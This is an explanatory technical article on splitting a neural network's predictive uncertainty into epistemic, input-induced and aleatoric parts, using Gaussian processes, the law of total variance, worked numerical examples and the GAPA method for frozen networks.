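# Splitting a neural network's predictive uncertainty into epistemic, input-induced and aleatoric parts

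## Background: predictive variance and Gaussian processes

A neural network that predicts a quantity, such as a wind speed or a price, can return a variance along with the prediction. This predictive variance describes how far the actual outcome is likely to be from the prediction. It has several unrelated causes, and some networks estimate a variance for each cause and report the total. This method is based on the rules for adding variances and on Gaussian processes, a statistical technique that learns a function from examples and estimates its uncertainty at every point.

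Wind measurement is a simple example. A hot-wire anemometer is a cheap wind sensor in which moving air cools an electrically heated wire, so the sensor's voltage changes with the wind speed. The voltage also depends on the air temperature, which makes the sensor less accurate outdoors. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibration of a Hot-Wire Anemometer With Gaussian Process Regression*, García-Ruiz, Blanco-Claraco and colleagues (2024) trained a Gaussian process to predict wind speed from both the voltage and the air temperature. They collected more than 4,000 readings in a wind tunnel, where an ultrasonic anemometer precise to ±2% supplied the reference speeds.

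Suppose a model of this kind predicts a wind speed of 14 m/s, give or take 2. The uncertainty might come from sparse training data. García-Ruiz and colleagues concentrated on speeds up to about 10–15 m/s and air between 19 and 30 °C, so their readings don't cover a strong wind on a freezing day. More wind-tunnel runs in the cold would help. Or the readings might be plentiful but the measured voltage slightly off, in which case the engineer needs a better sensor. Turbulence might also make the wind speed vary between moments with identical voltage and temperature. Neither more data nor a better sensor would remove that variation, so whoever uses the prediction has to plan for it.

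The error bar is ±2 in every case. To tell the cases apart, one needs the terms of the sum

total variance ≈ epistemic + input-induced + aleatoric

where the epistemic part comes from not knowing the function, the input-induced part from not knowing the exact value fed into it, and the aleatoric part from variation in the outcome that remains when both are known.

### Adding variances

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. The standard deviation, which is what most error bars show, is the square root of the variance. When two errors are independent, the variance of their sum equals the sum of their variances. For example, errors with standard deviations of 3 and 4 have variances of 9 and 16, which add to 25, so the combined standard deviation is 5. This is less than 3 + 4 = 7 because independent errors often have opposite signs and partly cancel. Removing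 the smaller error would therefore only shrink the error bar from 5 to 4.

Without independence there is an extra term, twice the covariance, which measures how far the two errors move together:

Var(A + B) = Var(A) + Var(B) + 2 Cov(A, B)

If the errors with standard deviations of 3 and 4 are perfectly correlated, the extra term is 24 and the total variance is 49, so the total standard deviation is 7, the sum of the two. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian et al., 2026) studies networks that stand in for expensive simulations of airflow and car crashes. Errors at different points on a car's body are correlated, so an engineer cannot calculate the uncertainty of the car's total drag by combining the standard deviations at those points as if the errors were independent.

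### The law of total variance

A second rule holds without any assumption of independence. Write x for the input, y for the outcome and θ for whatever determines the function, such as the weights of a network. The law of total variance is then

Var(y | x) = E[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var(E[y | x, θ])

The first term is the variance of the outcome under a single function, averaged over all the functions that remain plausible given the data. The second is the variance of those functions' mean predictions. The aleatoric part is usually defined as the first term and the epistemic part as the second.

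Suppose two functions are equally plausible, one giving the wind speed a mean of 4 m/s and a variance of 1 m²/s², the other a mean of 8 and a variance of 3. The average of the variances is 2. The variance of the means is 4, because each mean lies 2 from their average of 6. The total variance is therefore 6, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.4 m/s. Further data could rule out one of the functions, which would remove the 4 and leave a variance of 1 or 3, depending on which function remains.

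The epistemic part usually changes from one input to another even when the noise does not. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, work this out for a linear model, y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + ε, where the noise ε has variance σ². The aleatoric part is σ² everywhere. The epistemic part is

σ₁²x₁² + σ₂²x₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂x₁x₂

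where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two weights after training and ρ is their correlation. It grows as the inputs move away from zero. The noise variance is absent from this expression, though noisier training data would have left the weights themselves less certain.

In a second example from the same tutorial, Nemani and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to 50 noisy samples of a function of two inputs. A map of the total variance showed where it was high and low, but not where an engineer would benefit from taking more samples. Separate maps of the epistemic and aleatoric parts did show this. Nemani and colleagues also caution that the effect of new samples depends on their noise. Samples as noisy as the old ones lower the epistemic part and leave the aleatoric part about the same, while noisier samples still lower the epistemic part but raise the aleatoric part in the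 region they cover.

*Bayesian Kolmogorov-Arnold networks for trustworthy Reynolds-stress closures* (2026) applies this two-term split to a model of turbulent flow built from a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which learns its one-dimensional nonlinear functions instead of fixing them in advance. The method samples many versions of the network that are consistent with the data. The spread of their predictions is the epistemic part, and the average of a separately predicted noise variance is the aleatoric part.

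The law of total variance determines the total, but what to call each term is a matter of interpretation. Tangsali and colleagues trained on deterministic simulations, where the same input always produces the same output, so there was no physical randomness to estimate. Their fitted noise term covers the simulation detail that the network fails to reproduce, so they call it model discrepancy.

The two-term law also lacks a separate term for input noise, because both of its terms take x as given. Unless someone models it separately, an error in the voltage reading ends up in the noise term or goes uncounted. Nemani and colleagues class sensor noise in the inputs as aleatoric, and describe the common practice of leaving it out of training and propagating it through the trained model afterwards.

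### Gaussian-process regression

Applying the law requires a set of plausible functions. A Gaussian process supplies this set directly, without a list of weights. Rasmussen and Williams (2006) give the standard treatment in the chapter *Regression* of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*. They define a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which are jointly Gaussian. In regression, these variables are the values of the unknown function at different inputs.

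A kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. The most common choice is the squared exponential kernel, also called the RBF kernel:

k(x, x′) = a² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here a² is the variance at any point before training, and ℓ is the length scale, roughly the distance over which the function can change much. The correlation between function values is 0.61 at a distance of one length scale and 0.01 at three, so an observation three length scales away has almost no effect on the prediction.

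Training consists of conditioning on observed pairs of inputs and outcomes. With a mean of zero before training, the function's value at a new input x has the posterior mean m(x) and posterior variance s²(x):

m(x) = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

s²(x) = k(x,x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

Here k without arguments is the vector of kernel values between x and each training input, K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, y is the vector of observed outcomes, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. In the variance formula, the first term, k(x,x), is the variance of the function at x before training, and the second term is how much the observations reduce it.

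With a single training point x₁, the matrices become single numbers. If a² = 1, σ² = 0.1 and the observed outcome is 1.2, then m(x) = 1.2 k(x,x₁)/1.1 and s²(x) = 1 − k(x,x₁)²/1.1.

| Distance from the training point | k(x,x₁) | m(x) | s²(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| half a length scale | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| one length scale | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| two length scales | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
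| three length scales | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

One length scale away from the observed point, the variance has already returned to two thirds of its original value. Even a strong correlation leaves considerable uncertainty. In a noise-free example from *Introduction to Gaussian Processes*, a chapter of an online textbook, a correlation of 0.9 with the one observed point reduces the standard deviation from 1 before training to about 0.44. A correlation of 0.95 reduces it to about 0.31.

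Far from the data, the variance levels off at a², a kernel parameter that the modeller either chooses or fits to the training data. The epistemic variance at a very unfamiliar input is therefore only as sensible as the value of a².

The observed outcomes y appear in the formula for m(x) but not in the formula for s²(x). As Rasmussen and Williams point out, the variance depends only on where the training inputs lie. A very surprising measurement at x₁ would not change the last column of the table unless someone refitted the kernel's settings afterwards.

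The variance s²(x) describes uncertainty about the function's value. A new outcome also contains noise, so its predictive variance is s²(x) + σ². *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives this from the rule for sums of independent Gaussian terms. At the training point in the table, the total is 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19. Gaussian-process regression therefore splits predictive variance into an epistemic part, s²(x), and an aleatoric part, σ².

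The length scale strongly affects how much of the variation in the data the model attributes to the function and how much to noise. Rasmussen and Williams generated points from a process with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. They then fixed the length scale at two wrong values and refitted the other settings to the same data. With a length scale of 0.3, the fitted noise standard deviation fell to 0.00005, because a function that varies so quickly can pass through nearly every point. With a length scale of 3, it rose to 0.89, and the fit became a slowly varying curve with much of the variation treated as noise. The marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed outcomes averaged over all functions the kernel allows, was clearly higher for the correct settings in this example. Practitioners commonly choose the length scale by maximising it.

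Exact Gaussian-process regression is slow on large datasets because the computation needed to invert K + σ²I grows with the cube of the number of training points. For a robot-arm task with 44,484 training cases, Rasmussen and Williams reported results from an approximation built on a subset of 4,096. Inducing points are a small set of points, usually with fitted locations and values, used in place of the full training set so that only a small matrix has to be inverted. *Deep Gaussian Processes with Importance-Weighted Variational Inference* (Salimbeni, Dutordoir and colleagues, 2019) used 128 inducing points on datasets of up to about two million examples.

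### Layers that return a distribution

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs h and adds a constant, giving its pre-activation z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b. The neuron then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to z and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights w and the constants b. A frozen network is a trained network whose weights no longer change.

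In a frozen network with the activation function tanh, a pre-activation of 0.8 always yields 0.66, whether the training data produced thousands of pre-activations near 0.8 or none. A Gaussian-process layer replaces the fixed function with a Gaussian process, which returns a mean and a variance. For example, it might return 0.66 with a variance of 0.001 if there were many training pre-activations near 0.8, and 0.66 with a variance of 0.2 if there were none. The layer returns a distribution only in the sense that the next stage receives two numbers describing a Gaussian instead of one number.

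Researchers have put Gaussian process layers in different parts of the network. Salimbeni and colleagues build the whole network from stacked Gaussian process layers. They use these layers for epistemic uncertainty and add separate layers, which inject random extra inputs, for aleatoric uncertainty. Tangsali and colleagues keep an ordinary network and replace only its output stage with a Gaussian process, whose kernel measures distance between the features that the earlier layers compute. If the network gives an unfamiliar car body features close to those of training examples, the epistemic variance stays low. In *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) replace activation functions inside a frozen network with Gaussian processes, a method they call Gaussian Process Activations (GAPA).

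The formulas for m(x) and s²(x) require an exact input x. In a stack of Gaussian processes, only the first layer can have one, because each later layer receives a distribution from the layer before it. The inputs to these later layers are therefore uncertain even when the sensor is perfect.

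## What the three parts mean and the exact formula for their sum

When the input to a Gaussian process is uncertain, the posterior variance s²(x) at a single value of x does not capture all of the predictive uncertainty, because the true input might lie elsewhere, where the function has a different mean and variance. The law of total variance gives an exact formula for this case. Its terms are easier to interpret if we define each part of the uncertainty by the action that would reduce it.

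### What would shrink each part

The epistemic part shrinks as outcomes are observed at inputs close to the one in question. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, give an extreme example using a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. They trained it on data from a ship's gas turbine in which the air temperature and pressure at the compressor inlet never changed. The epistemic uncertainty was highly sensitive to both inputs, because no record showed what a different temperature or pressure would do, and more records at the same settings would not have shown this either.

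More data is a reliable remedy only if the model can represent the true process. In *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026) prove that an entropy-based measure of epistemic uncertainty vanishes as the training set grows if the model can represent the process and its parameters converge to the correct values. A Gaussian process with a badly chosen kernel doesn't meet these conditions, but its posterior variance still falls with every added training point, however poor the fit.

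Measuring the input more precisely reduces the input-induced part. Suppose the wind speed predicted from a hot-wire anemometer's voltage changes by 50 m/s per volt near the current reading. A voltage error with a standard deviation of 0.01 V then produces a prediction error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, even if the engineer knows the function perfectly. Extra wind-tunnel runs would not reduce that error.

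Reducing the aleatoric part requires changing the prediction problem itself. In *Modeling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with Bayesian Neural Networks and Latent Variables*, Depeweg (2019) gives the example of predicting traffic at an intersection from the day of the week. Mondays are usually busy, but some are public holidays, so traffic varies between Mondays in a way that the day of the week can't predict, however much data the model has. If the model also received the holiday calendar, much of this variation would become predictable.

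The aleatoric part also depends on what the user wants to predict. Martin and Elster (2021), in *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning*, point out that the variance of the output noise belongs in the total only if the target is a new noisy observation. An engineer estimating the average wind speed at a given voltage and temperature should leave out the variance due to turbulence, but should include it when predicting the wind speed at this moment.

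### Where uncertainty enters and whether anyone can reduce it

"Input-induced" describes where uncertainty enters the calculation, whereas "epistemic" and "aleatoric" usually describe whether it can be reduced. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. By this definition, the category depends on the modeller's options as well as on the physical process.

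Uncertainty about an input can therefore be epistemic or aleatory. Uncertainty about a voltage is epistemic if an engineer can measure it again with a better meter, and aleatory if the voltage comes from last year's log and nobody can repeat the measurement. The effect on the predicted wind speed is the same in both cases. The input-induced part covers all uncertainty that comes through the input, whichever kind it is, so it is not a third kind. The epistemic part of the three-part sum is narrower than epistemic uncertainty in Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's sense, because it only covers uncertainty about the function.

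In GAPA, Bergna and colleagues' method for frozen networks, the formula for each layer has three terms, labelled epistemic, input uncertainty and aleatoric. Uncertainty about the first layer's function enters the second layer's formula as input uncertainty, even though data closer to the new case would reduce it.

The category can also depend on the question. Lecture slides from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, use the example of a crack growing in a weld, where growth depends on local conditions such as the metal's copper content. An aleatory model is appropriate for a randomly sampled location, because the conditions follow a statistical distribution, but an epistemic model fits better for one specific location, where an inspector could in principle find out the actual conditions. The same applies to input errors. A manufacturer rating thousands of future readings from a sensor will treat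 the errors as random variation, while an operator with one doubtful reading may think the true value is worth checking.

A medical example that Depeweg takes from earlier work shows how easily the two classifications get mixed up. A doctor who is unsure because she knows too little about a disease can consult the literature. If she is unsure because the patient's condition is only partly observed, she can order more tests. Depeweg classes the second kind of uncertainty as aleatoric and calls aleatoric uncertainty irreducible, yet the tests would reduce it. This is consistent if "irreducible" means that more training examples with the same inputs would not reduce the uncertainty.

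### The dispute over input noise

Researchers who model input noise explicitly disagree about which category it belongs to. Martin and Elster treat it as aleatoric. They use an errors-in-variables model, a regression model in which the recorded input x differs from the true input ζ by a random error:

x = ζ + ε_x,  y = f(ζ) + ε_y

Even with unlimited training data, ζ would remain uncertain for a new reading, and so would f(ζ). Martin and Elster add that standard fitting methods give biased results when the recorded inputs are noisy.

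Martin and Elster found it difficult to separate the two errors. When they tried to learn the size of the input noise from the data, the estimate often shrank to zero, so they fixed the ratio of the input noise's standard deviation to the output noise's in advance. As they raised this ratio, the model attributed more of the variance to the input and less to the outcome. Their input-induced part therefore depends on the assumed ratio as well as the data. Outside knowledge of the sensor would provide a firmer basis, and Valdenegro-Toro, de Jong and Zullich (2024) note in *Unified Uncertainties* that many sensors have a known precision. Depth cameras such as the Kinect are less precise for more distant objects.

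Depeweg also puts uncertain inputs in the aleatoric category, but they are inputs that nobody recorded at all. The model is

y = f(x, z; W) + ε

where W stands for the network's weights and z is a latent variable, an extra input with an unknown value for every example. In the traffic problem, z could represent whether the day is a holiday. During training, the method infers a distribution over z for each example from the observed outcome. A new example has no observed outcome yet, so the method draws z from the same Gaussian distribution every time, however much training data there is. The network can transform these draws into complicated noise, such as outcomes that cluster around two separate values.

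Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues consider input uncertainty aleatoric at its source, because it comes from the sensor and more data does not reduce it. But they argue that it becomes epistemic after passing through the network, because the uncertainty in the output then depends on the model's equations. Their final formula lists it as a separate term: predictive uncertainty = aleatoric + epistemic + input.

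The claim about the output is hard to reconcile with the usual meaning of epistemic uncertainty. Even if unlimited data revealed the function exactly, a noisy voltage would still produce an uncertain wind speed. Passing the voltage error through an equation changes its size, but more training data still can't reduce it. Input noise does raise epistemic uncertainty in a narrower sense, because the true input may lie in a region with little training data, where the model's estimate of the function is less certain.

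Davis and Renganathan (2026), in *A Bayesian latent Gaussian process framework for aerodynamic uncertainty quantification*, treat unknown inputs as epistemic. Their challenge problem concerned the lift, drag and pitching moment of an aircraft wing section with a flap. The organisers supplied reference data at only seven operating conditions and gave the inputs as intervals: the angle of attack to within 0.02°, the flap angle to within 0.1° and the Reynolds number, which characterises the airflow, to within 3,500. Each input has a definite true value somewhere in its interval. Davis and Renganathan put a probability distribution on each interval and used the measured forces to estimate that value.

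For the conditions the method had to predict, between 94.2% and 95.8% of its predictive samples fell inside the organisers' 95% intervals. This is good evidence for its estimate of the total uncertainty, but it does not test how the method divides that total into parts, because the organisers released intervals only for the total.

In Davis and Renganathan's problem, both the training inputs and the new input contain errors. Errors in the training inputs make the function harder to learn, so they add to the epistemic part, and more training data can average them out. An error in the new input remains even when the function is fully known, and it produces the input-induced part. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which ways of reducing uncertainty count. Martin and Elster ask whether a larger training set would remove the uncertainty, whereas Davis and Renganathan start from the fact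 that the true value exists and that evidence can narrow it down. A separate input-induced part avoids having to choose between these views, but someone deciding whether to buy a better sensor still needs to know where the input uncertainty came from.

### The exact formula

Let X be the unknown true input, f the unknown function and ε the noise in the outcome, so that

y = f(X) + ε

As before, m(x) and s²(x) are the posterior mean and variance of the function at x. The noise variance σ²(x) may vary with the input. The derivation applies the law of total variance to one unknown at a time.

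With the input fixed at x and the function fixed as well, only the noise varies, so the outcome has mean f(x) and variance σ²(x). If the function is now allowed to vary over everything that is plausible given the data, the outcome has mean m(x) and variance s²(x) + σ²(x). Finally, X varies too. The total variance is the average of the variance at each input plus the variance of the mean across inputs:

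Var(y) = E_X[s²(X)] + Var_X[m(X)] + E_X[σ²(X)]

The subscript X means the average or variance is over the possible values of the input. The first term is the epistemic part, the second the input-induced part and the third the aleatoric part. *A Tutorial on Gaussian Process Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (2024) uses the same split into expected posterior variance and variance of the posterior mean. Model predictive control steers a machine by repeatedly predicting its future states, so its inputs are often uncertain predictions. Martin and Elster derive the same three terms for a neural network, where the distribution over functions comes from uncertain weights.

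The single training point from the earlier table shows why the epistemic part is an average. In that table, the posterior variance rises from 0.09 at the training point to 0.67 one length scale away. Suppose the input reading matches the training point exactly, but the true input varies around it with a standard deviation of half a length scale. Averaging s²(X) over this distribution gives 0.26, nearly three times the value at the reading, because the true input may be further from the only observation.

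The formula's most restrictive assumption is that X is independent of f given the training data, so learning the true input would reveal nothing new about the function. Martin and Elster assume this when they treat the true value of a new input as independent of the true values behind the training set. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high both in the wind tunnel and in the field could violate this assumption, because its error would affect both the learned function and the new input.

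Repeated forecasting also violates it. *Gaussian Process Priors with Uncertain Inputs* (Girard, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2002) forecasts a time series several steps ahead by feeding each prediction back into the same Gaussian process. If the true function lies above the posterior mean at the first step, the next input will be higher than expected, and the function may well lie above its mean there too, so the errors at the two steps are related. The formula then holds only if m(x) and s²(x) are replaced by the mean and variance of f(x) given X = x.

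The noise must have zero mean for every input and function, since otherwise part of it would act as a change in the function. The variances must be finite, and m(x) and s²(x) must be the correct mean and variance for the model's distribution over functions. If a method approximates m(x) and s²(x), for instance with inducing points, the formula gives the exact sum of the approximate values.

The distribution of X must describe the true input given the reading, which can differ from the distribution of the sensor's errors. Suppose the reading is 2 and the sensor's error variance is 1. If all true values were equally plausible beforehand, X has mean 2 and variance 1. Martin and Elster also give the result for true values that follow a Gaussian distribution around zero. If that distribution has variance 4, X has variance 0.8 and mean 1.6. The mean is below 2 because a reading of 2 is more likely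 to be an overestimate than an underestimate.

The derivation doesn't require a linear function or Gaussian variables. However, the formula gives only the variance of the prediction, not the shape of its distribution. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) points out that the prediction is generally no longer Gaussian once the input is random, and that its full distribution usually has no closed form. An interval of two standard deviations either side of the mean may therefore contain noticeably more or less than 95% of outcomes.

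Variances also don't capture every disagreement between plausible functions. Guilhoto and colleagues note that two hypotheses may have the same mean and variance but make different outcomes likely. For example, the outcome might be either −1 or +1, each with probability one half, under one hypothesis, and Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 under another. The epistemic part is then zero because the means agree, although a few observations would show which hypothesis is right.

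### Averaging in the other order

The derivation let the function vary first and the input second. The opposite order is equally valid. For one fixed function, the mean outcome is E_X[f(X)], and the variance is Var_X[f(X)] plus the average noise variance. Letting the function vary then gives

Var(y) = Var_f(E_X[f(X)]) + E_f(Var_X[f(X)]) + E_X[σ²(X)]

The subscript f means the average or variance is over the plausible functions. The terms are again the epistemic, input-induced and aleatoric parts, but the first two generally have different values from before.

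A linear function makes the difference easy to calculate. Let f(x) = wx, where the slope w has mean 2 and variance 0.5. The input X has mean 1 and variance 0.4, and the noise has variance 0.1.

If the function varies first, the posterior mean is m(x) = 2x and the posterior variance is s²(x) = 0.5x². The average of X² is the square of X's mean plus X's variance, 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. The epistemic part is 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7, and the input-induced part is 2² × 0.4 = 1.6. Adding the noise gives a total of 2.4.

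If the input varies first, the average of wX for a given slope is w, because X has mean 1. The epistemic part is therefore the variance of w, which is 0.5. The variance of wX for a given slope is 0.4w². The average of w² is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5, so the input-induced part is 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8. The total is again 2.4.

| What varies first | Epistemic | Input-induced | Aleatoric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
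| The function | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| The input | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 2.4 |

The difference of 0.2 is the interaction term, the variance that exists only when both the function and the input are uncertain. It arises because an input error changes the output more when the slope is steeper, and the slope is itself uncertain. In this example it equals the product of the slope and input variances, 0.5 × 0.4. The four terms are 0.5 from the slope alone, 1.6 from the input alone, 0.2 from the interaction and 0.1 from the noise.

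Each row of the table corresponds to a sequence of remedies. Suppose an engineer learns the exact input and then the exact slope. On average, learning the input lowers the variance by 1.6, from 2.4 to 0.8, and learning the slope then lowers it by 0.7, to 0.1. If the engineer learns the slope first, the variance falls by 0.5, and then by 1.8 once the input is known. The interaction term disappears only with the second step, so the decomposition includes it in the reduction from whichever remedy comes last.

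*Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance* (Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke, 2026) treats order dependence in general. For a given model and dataset, the total variance is fixed and the noise term is the same in both orders, but the other two terms can change with the order. An earlier paper, *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024), is named for the fixed total.

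An example from Chaudhuri and colleagues can describe a detector that registers each passing particle with probability one half. The number of particles follows a Poisson distribution with an unknown average rate. Suppose past data give this rate a mean of 10 and a variance of 2. The number of registered particles has a total variance of 5.5. In one order, 2.5 comes from the detector's random misses, 2.5 from variation in the number of particles and 0.5 from not knowing the rate. In the other order, the misses still contribute 2.5, but the number of particles contributes 3.0 and the unknown rate contributes nothing, because someone who knew how many particles had passed would learn nothing more about the registered count from the rate.

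When X and f are independent, the epistemic part is always at least as large when the function varies first as when the input varies first, so the interaction term is never negative. This is because Var_f(E_X[f(X)]) is the variance of an average over many inputs, and errors in the function at different inputs can partly cancel in that average. In the detector example, X and f are not independent, because the number of particles depends on the rate, and the epistemic part is instead larger when the number of particles varies first.

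In a Gaussian process the interaction can be the largest term. With the single training point and the uncertain input described above, the two orders give:

| What varies first | Epistemic | Input-induced | Aleatoric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The function | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| The input | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

The posterior mean m(x) peaks at the training point and is nearly flat around it, so moving the input a little barely changes m(x). The individual plausible functions are not flat there, but some rise and others fall, so their slopes cancel in the mean. With current knowledge of the function, learning the exact input would lower the variance by only 0.02 on average. Once more data had revealed the function, the same input uncertainty would account for a variance of 0.19 on average. An engineer who looked only at the first row might conclude that sensor precision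 hardly matters, but it would matter after the next round of data collection.

Published methods use both orders, so two methods could agree on every probability and still report different epistemic variances. Martin and Elster and Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues define the epistemic part as the variance across functions at each input, averaged over inputs, so it includes the interaction. Depeweg and Guilhoto and colleagues instead use the variance of each function's average prediction. The interaction between the weights and the latent input therefore counts as aleatoric in Depeweg's network.

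The choice of order may also explain part of Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues' claim that input uncertainty turns into epistemic uncertainty. In the linear example, if the function varies first, raising the input variance from 0.4 to 1 raises the epistemic part from 0.7 to 1.0, even though the slope is no less certain. If the input varies first, the epistemic part stays at 0.5. Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues' estimators let the function vary first, and their epistemic estimates rose when they added input noise to a toy classification problem.

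*Testing for the Important Components of Posterior Predictive Variance* (2022) proposes choosing among decompositions by how well their prediction intervals cover the outcomes, preferring the smallest variance. This can help when dropping small terms makes the totals differ. It cannot distinguish between the two complete orders, because they have the same total. Choosing between them depends on which remedy the user would try first, and reporting the interaction as a fourth term avoids the choice.

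In practice, the choice of order often depends on which is easier to compute. If the function varies first, the formula needs only m(x) and s²(x), which a Gaussian process layer returns for each input. The other order also needs the covariance between the function's values at different inputs, because it uses the variance of the function's average over inputs, which depends on those covariances.

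### Evaluating the epistemic part only at the mean input

Even the more convenient order requires averaging over all possible inputs. Bergna and colleagues avoid this in GAPA by calculating the posterior variance only at the mean input. They then add the noise variance and a first-order approximation of the input-induced part, calculated as the squared slope of the mean function times the input variance.

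In the linear example, the posterior variance at the mean input of 1 is 0.5 × 1² = 0.5. The squared slope times the input variance is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, which is exact because the mean function is a straight line. Adding the noise gives 0.5 + 1.6 + 0.1 = 2.2 instead of 2.4, because none of the three parts includes the interaction term of 0.2. The standard deviation is 1.48 instead of 1.55, which is only about 4% too small in this example.

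The error is much larger if the slope and the input both have a mean of zero, with the same variances as before. This can easily happen, because modellers often rescale each input to average zero over the dataset, and a mean slope of zero only requires that the data favour neither a rising nor a falling function. With both means at zero, the posterior variance at the mean input is 0.5 × 0² = 0 and the input-induced term is 0² × 0.4 = 0, so the shortcut gives a total of 0.1, all of it noise.

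The correct total is 0.3. The slope and the input can each be positive or negative, so their product has a variance of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. This 0.2 is entirely epistemic if the function varies first and entirely input-induced if the input varies first. Learning only the slope or only the input would not reduce the variance on average, but learning both would remove the 0.2. The shortcut omits the 0.2 and gives a standard deviation of 0.32 instead of 0.55.

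## Estimating the epistemic part in a Gaussian-process layer

The formulas so far take the posterior variance s²(x) as given. In a network layer it has to be constructed, and what it measures depends on what the Gaussian process treats as data. GAPA adds a variance to a frozen network using only the training inputs. The sparse variational Gaussian-process Kolmogorov-Arnold network (SVGP-KAN) learns its layer functions from the outcomes and obtains a variance from the same training. The two variances therefore measure different things, although both are called "epistemic".

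### The GAPA procedure

Bergna and colleagues choose one or more layers of a frozen network and proceed as follows:

1. They run the training inputs through the network once and store the chosen layer's pre-activations.
2. They compress this store with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into clusters and returns the centre of each. The centres serve as inducing points.
3. They give each neuron a Gaussian process whose prior mean is the neuron's own activation function φ, and condition it on the exact values of φ at the inducing points.
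4. For a new input, they look up the 50 inducing points closest to its pre-activations.
5. They calculate each neuron's posterior variance from those 50 points and pass it on together with the usual activation.

None of these steps uses an outcome or changes a weight.

The choice of prior mean in step 3 keeps the network's predictions the same. With a prior mean of φ instead of zero, the posterior mean at a new point z is

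m(z) = φ(z) + kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹(y − φ(Z))

where Z stands for the inducing points, y for the observed values there and σₙ² for a tiny noise variance that keeps the matrix inversion stable. The bracket on the right contains the residuals, the differences between the observations and the prior mean. In GAPA the observations are themselves φ(Z), so every residual is zero and m(z) = φ(z) everywhere. If φ is tanh and an inducing point lies at 0.8, both the prior mean and the observation are 0.66, which leaves nothing to correct.

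The posterior variance sᵢ²(z) of neuron i follows from the earlier formula for s²(x), with the inducing points in place of the training inputs and σₙ² in place of σ². Steps 2 and 4 make this computation feasible. Bergna and colleagues stored about 12 million pre-activations from a language model, and a matrix with 12 million rows is too large to invert. With 50 neighbours, each neuron needs only a 50 × 50 matrix.

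The body of the paper describes choosing inducing points with k-means. According to an appendix, however, the main results used farthest-first selection, which starts from one training point and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen. In a comparison on two image datasets, k-means reached its best performance with considerably fewer points than farthest-first selection did.

### Setting the length scale and amplitude without training

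The kernel is again the squared exponential, with amplitude aᵢ for neuron i and length scale ℓ. It uses the Euclidean distance between two vectors of pre-activations, each covering all the neurons in the layer. So although neuron i's activation depends only on its own pre-activation, its variance depends on all of them.

The first version of the method, described in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2025), gave each neuron a one-dimensional Gaussian process that used only that neuron's pre-activation. If an input had a familiar value in every neuron but an unfamiliar combination of values, the 2025 version would give it a low variance, while the 2026 version could give it a high one.

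Bergna and colleagues calculate ℓ and aᵢ from two statistics instead of fitting them to outcomes. The length scale ℓ is the median distance between pairs of training points, estimated from a million random pairs. The amplitude aᵢ is the standard deviation of neuron i's pre-activations over the training set.

Because every neuron in a layer has the same length scale and the same 50 neighbours, its variance is a product:

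sᵢ²(z) ≈ aᵢ² d(z)

The factor d(z) lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every neuron, so a layer of 200 neurons produces a single number for how unfamiliar the input is, multiplied by 200 constants that don't depend on the input. The approximation ignores only the stabilising term σₙ².

The amplitude rule can assign a bounded activation function more uncertainty than its range allows. For example, if a tanh neuron's pre-activations have a standard deviation of 3, the rule also gives its activation a standard deviation of 3 far from the training data, even though tanh only takes values between −1 and 1.

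In the 2025 version, Bergna and colleagues instead set the length scale to the 25th percentile of the distances between inducing points, and the squared amplitude to the larger of 1 and the variance of the neuron's outputs. For the same tanh neuron, this gives a variance of 1 far from the data rather than 9. They then rescaled the network's final output variance with two fitted numbers. Both sets of rules are reasonable, but neither involves comparing the neuron's variance with any prediction error, so the size of the variance is partly a convention.

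### Conditioning on fewer points

Using 50 inducing points instead of all of them changes the variance in a known direction. Bergna and colleagues prove a lemma: if the kernel settings and noise variance stay fixed, a Gaussian process conditioned on a subset of points has at least as much posterior variance at every input as one conditioned on the full set. The proof uses the rule for conditioning jointly Gaussian variables. The extra points B reduce the variance that remains after conditioning on the subset A by

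k*ᵀ(K* + σₙ²I)⁻¹k*

where k* contains the covariances between the function at the new input and at the points in B, and K* those among the points in B, all calculated after conditioning on A. This quantity can't be negative.

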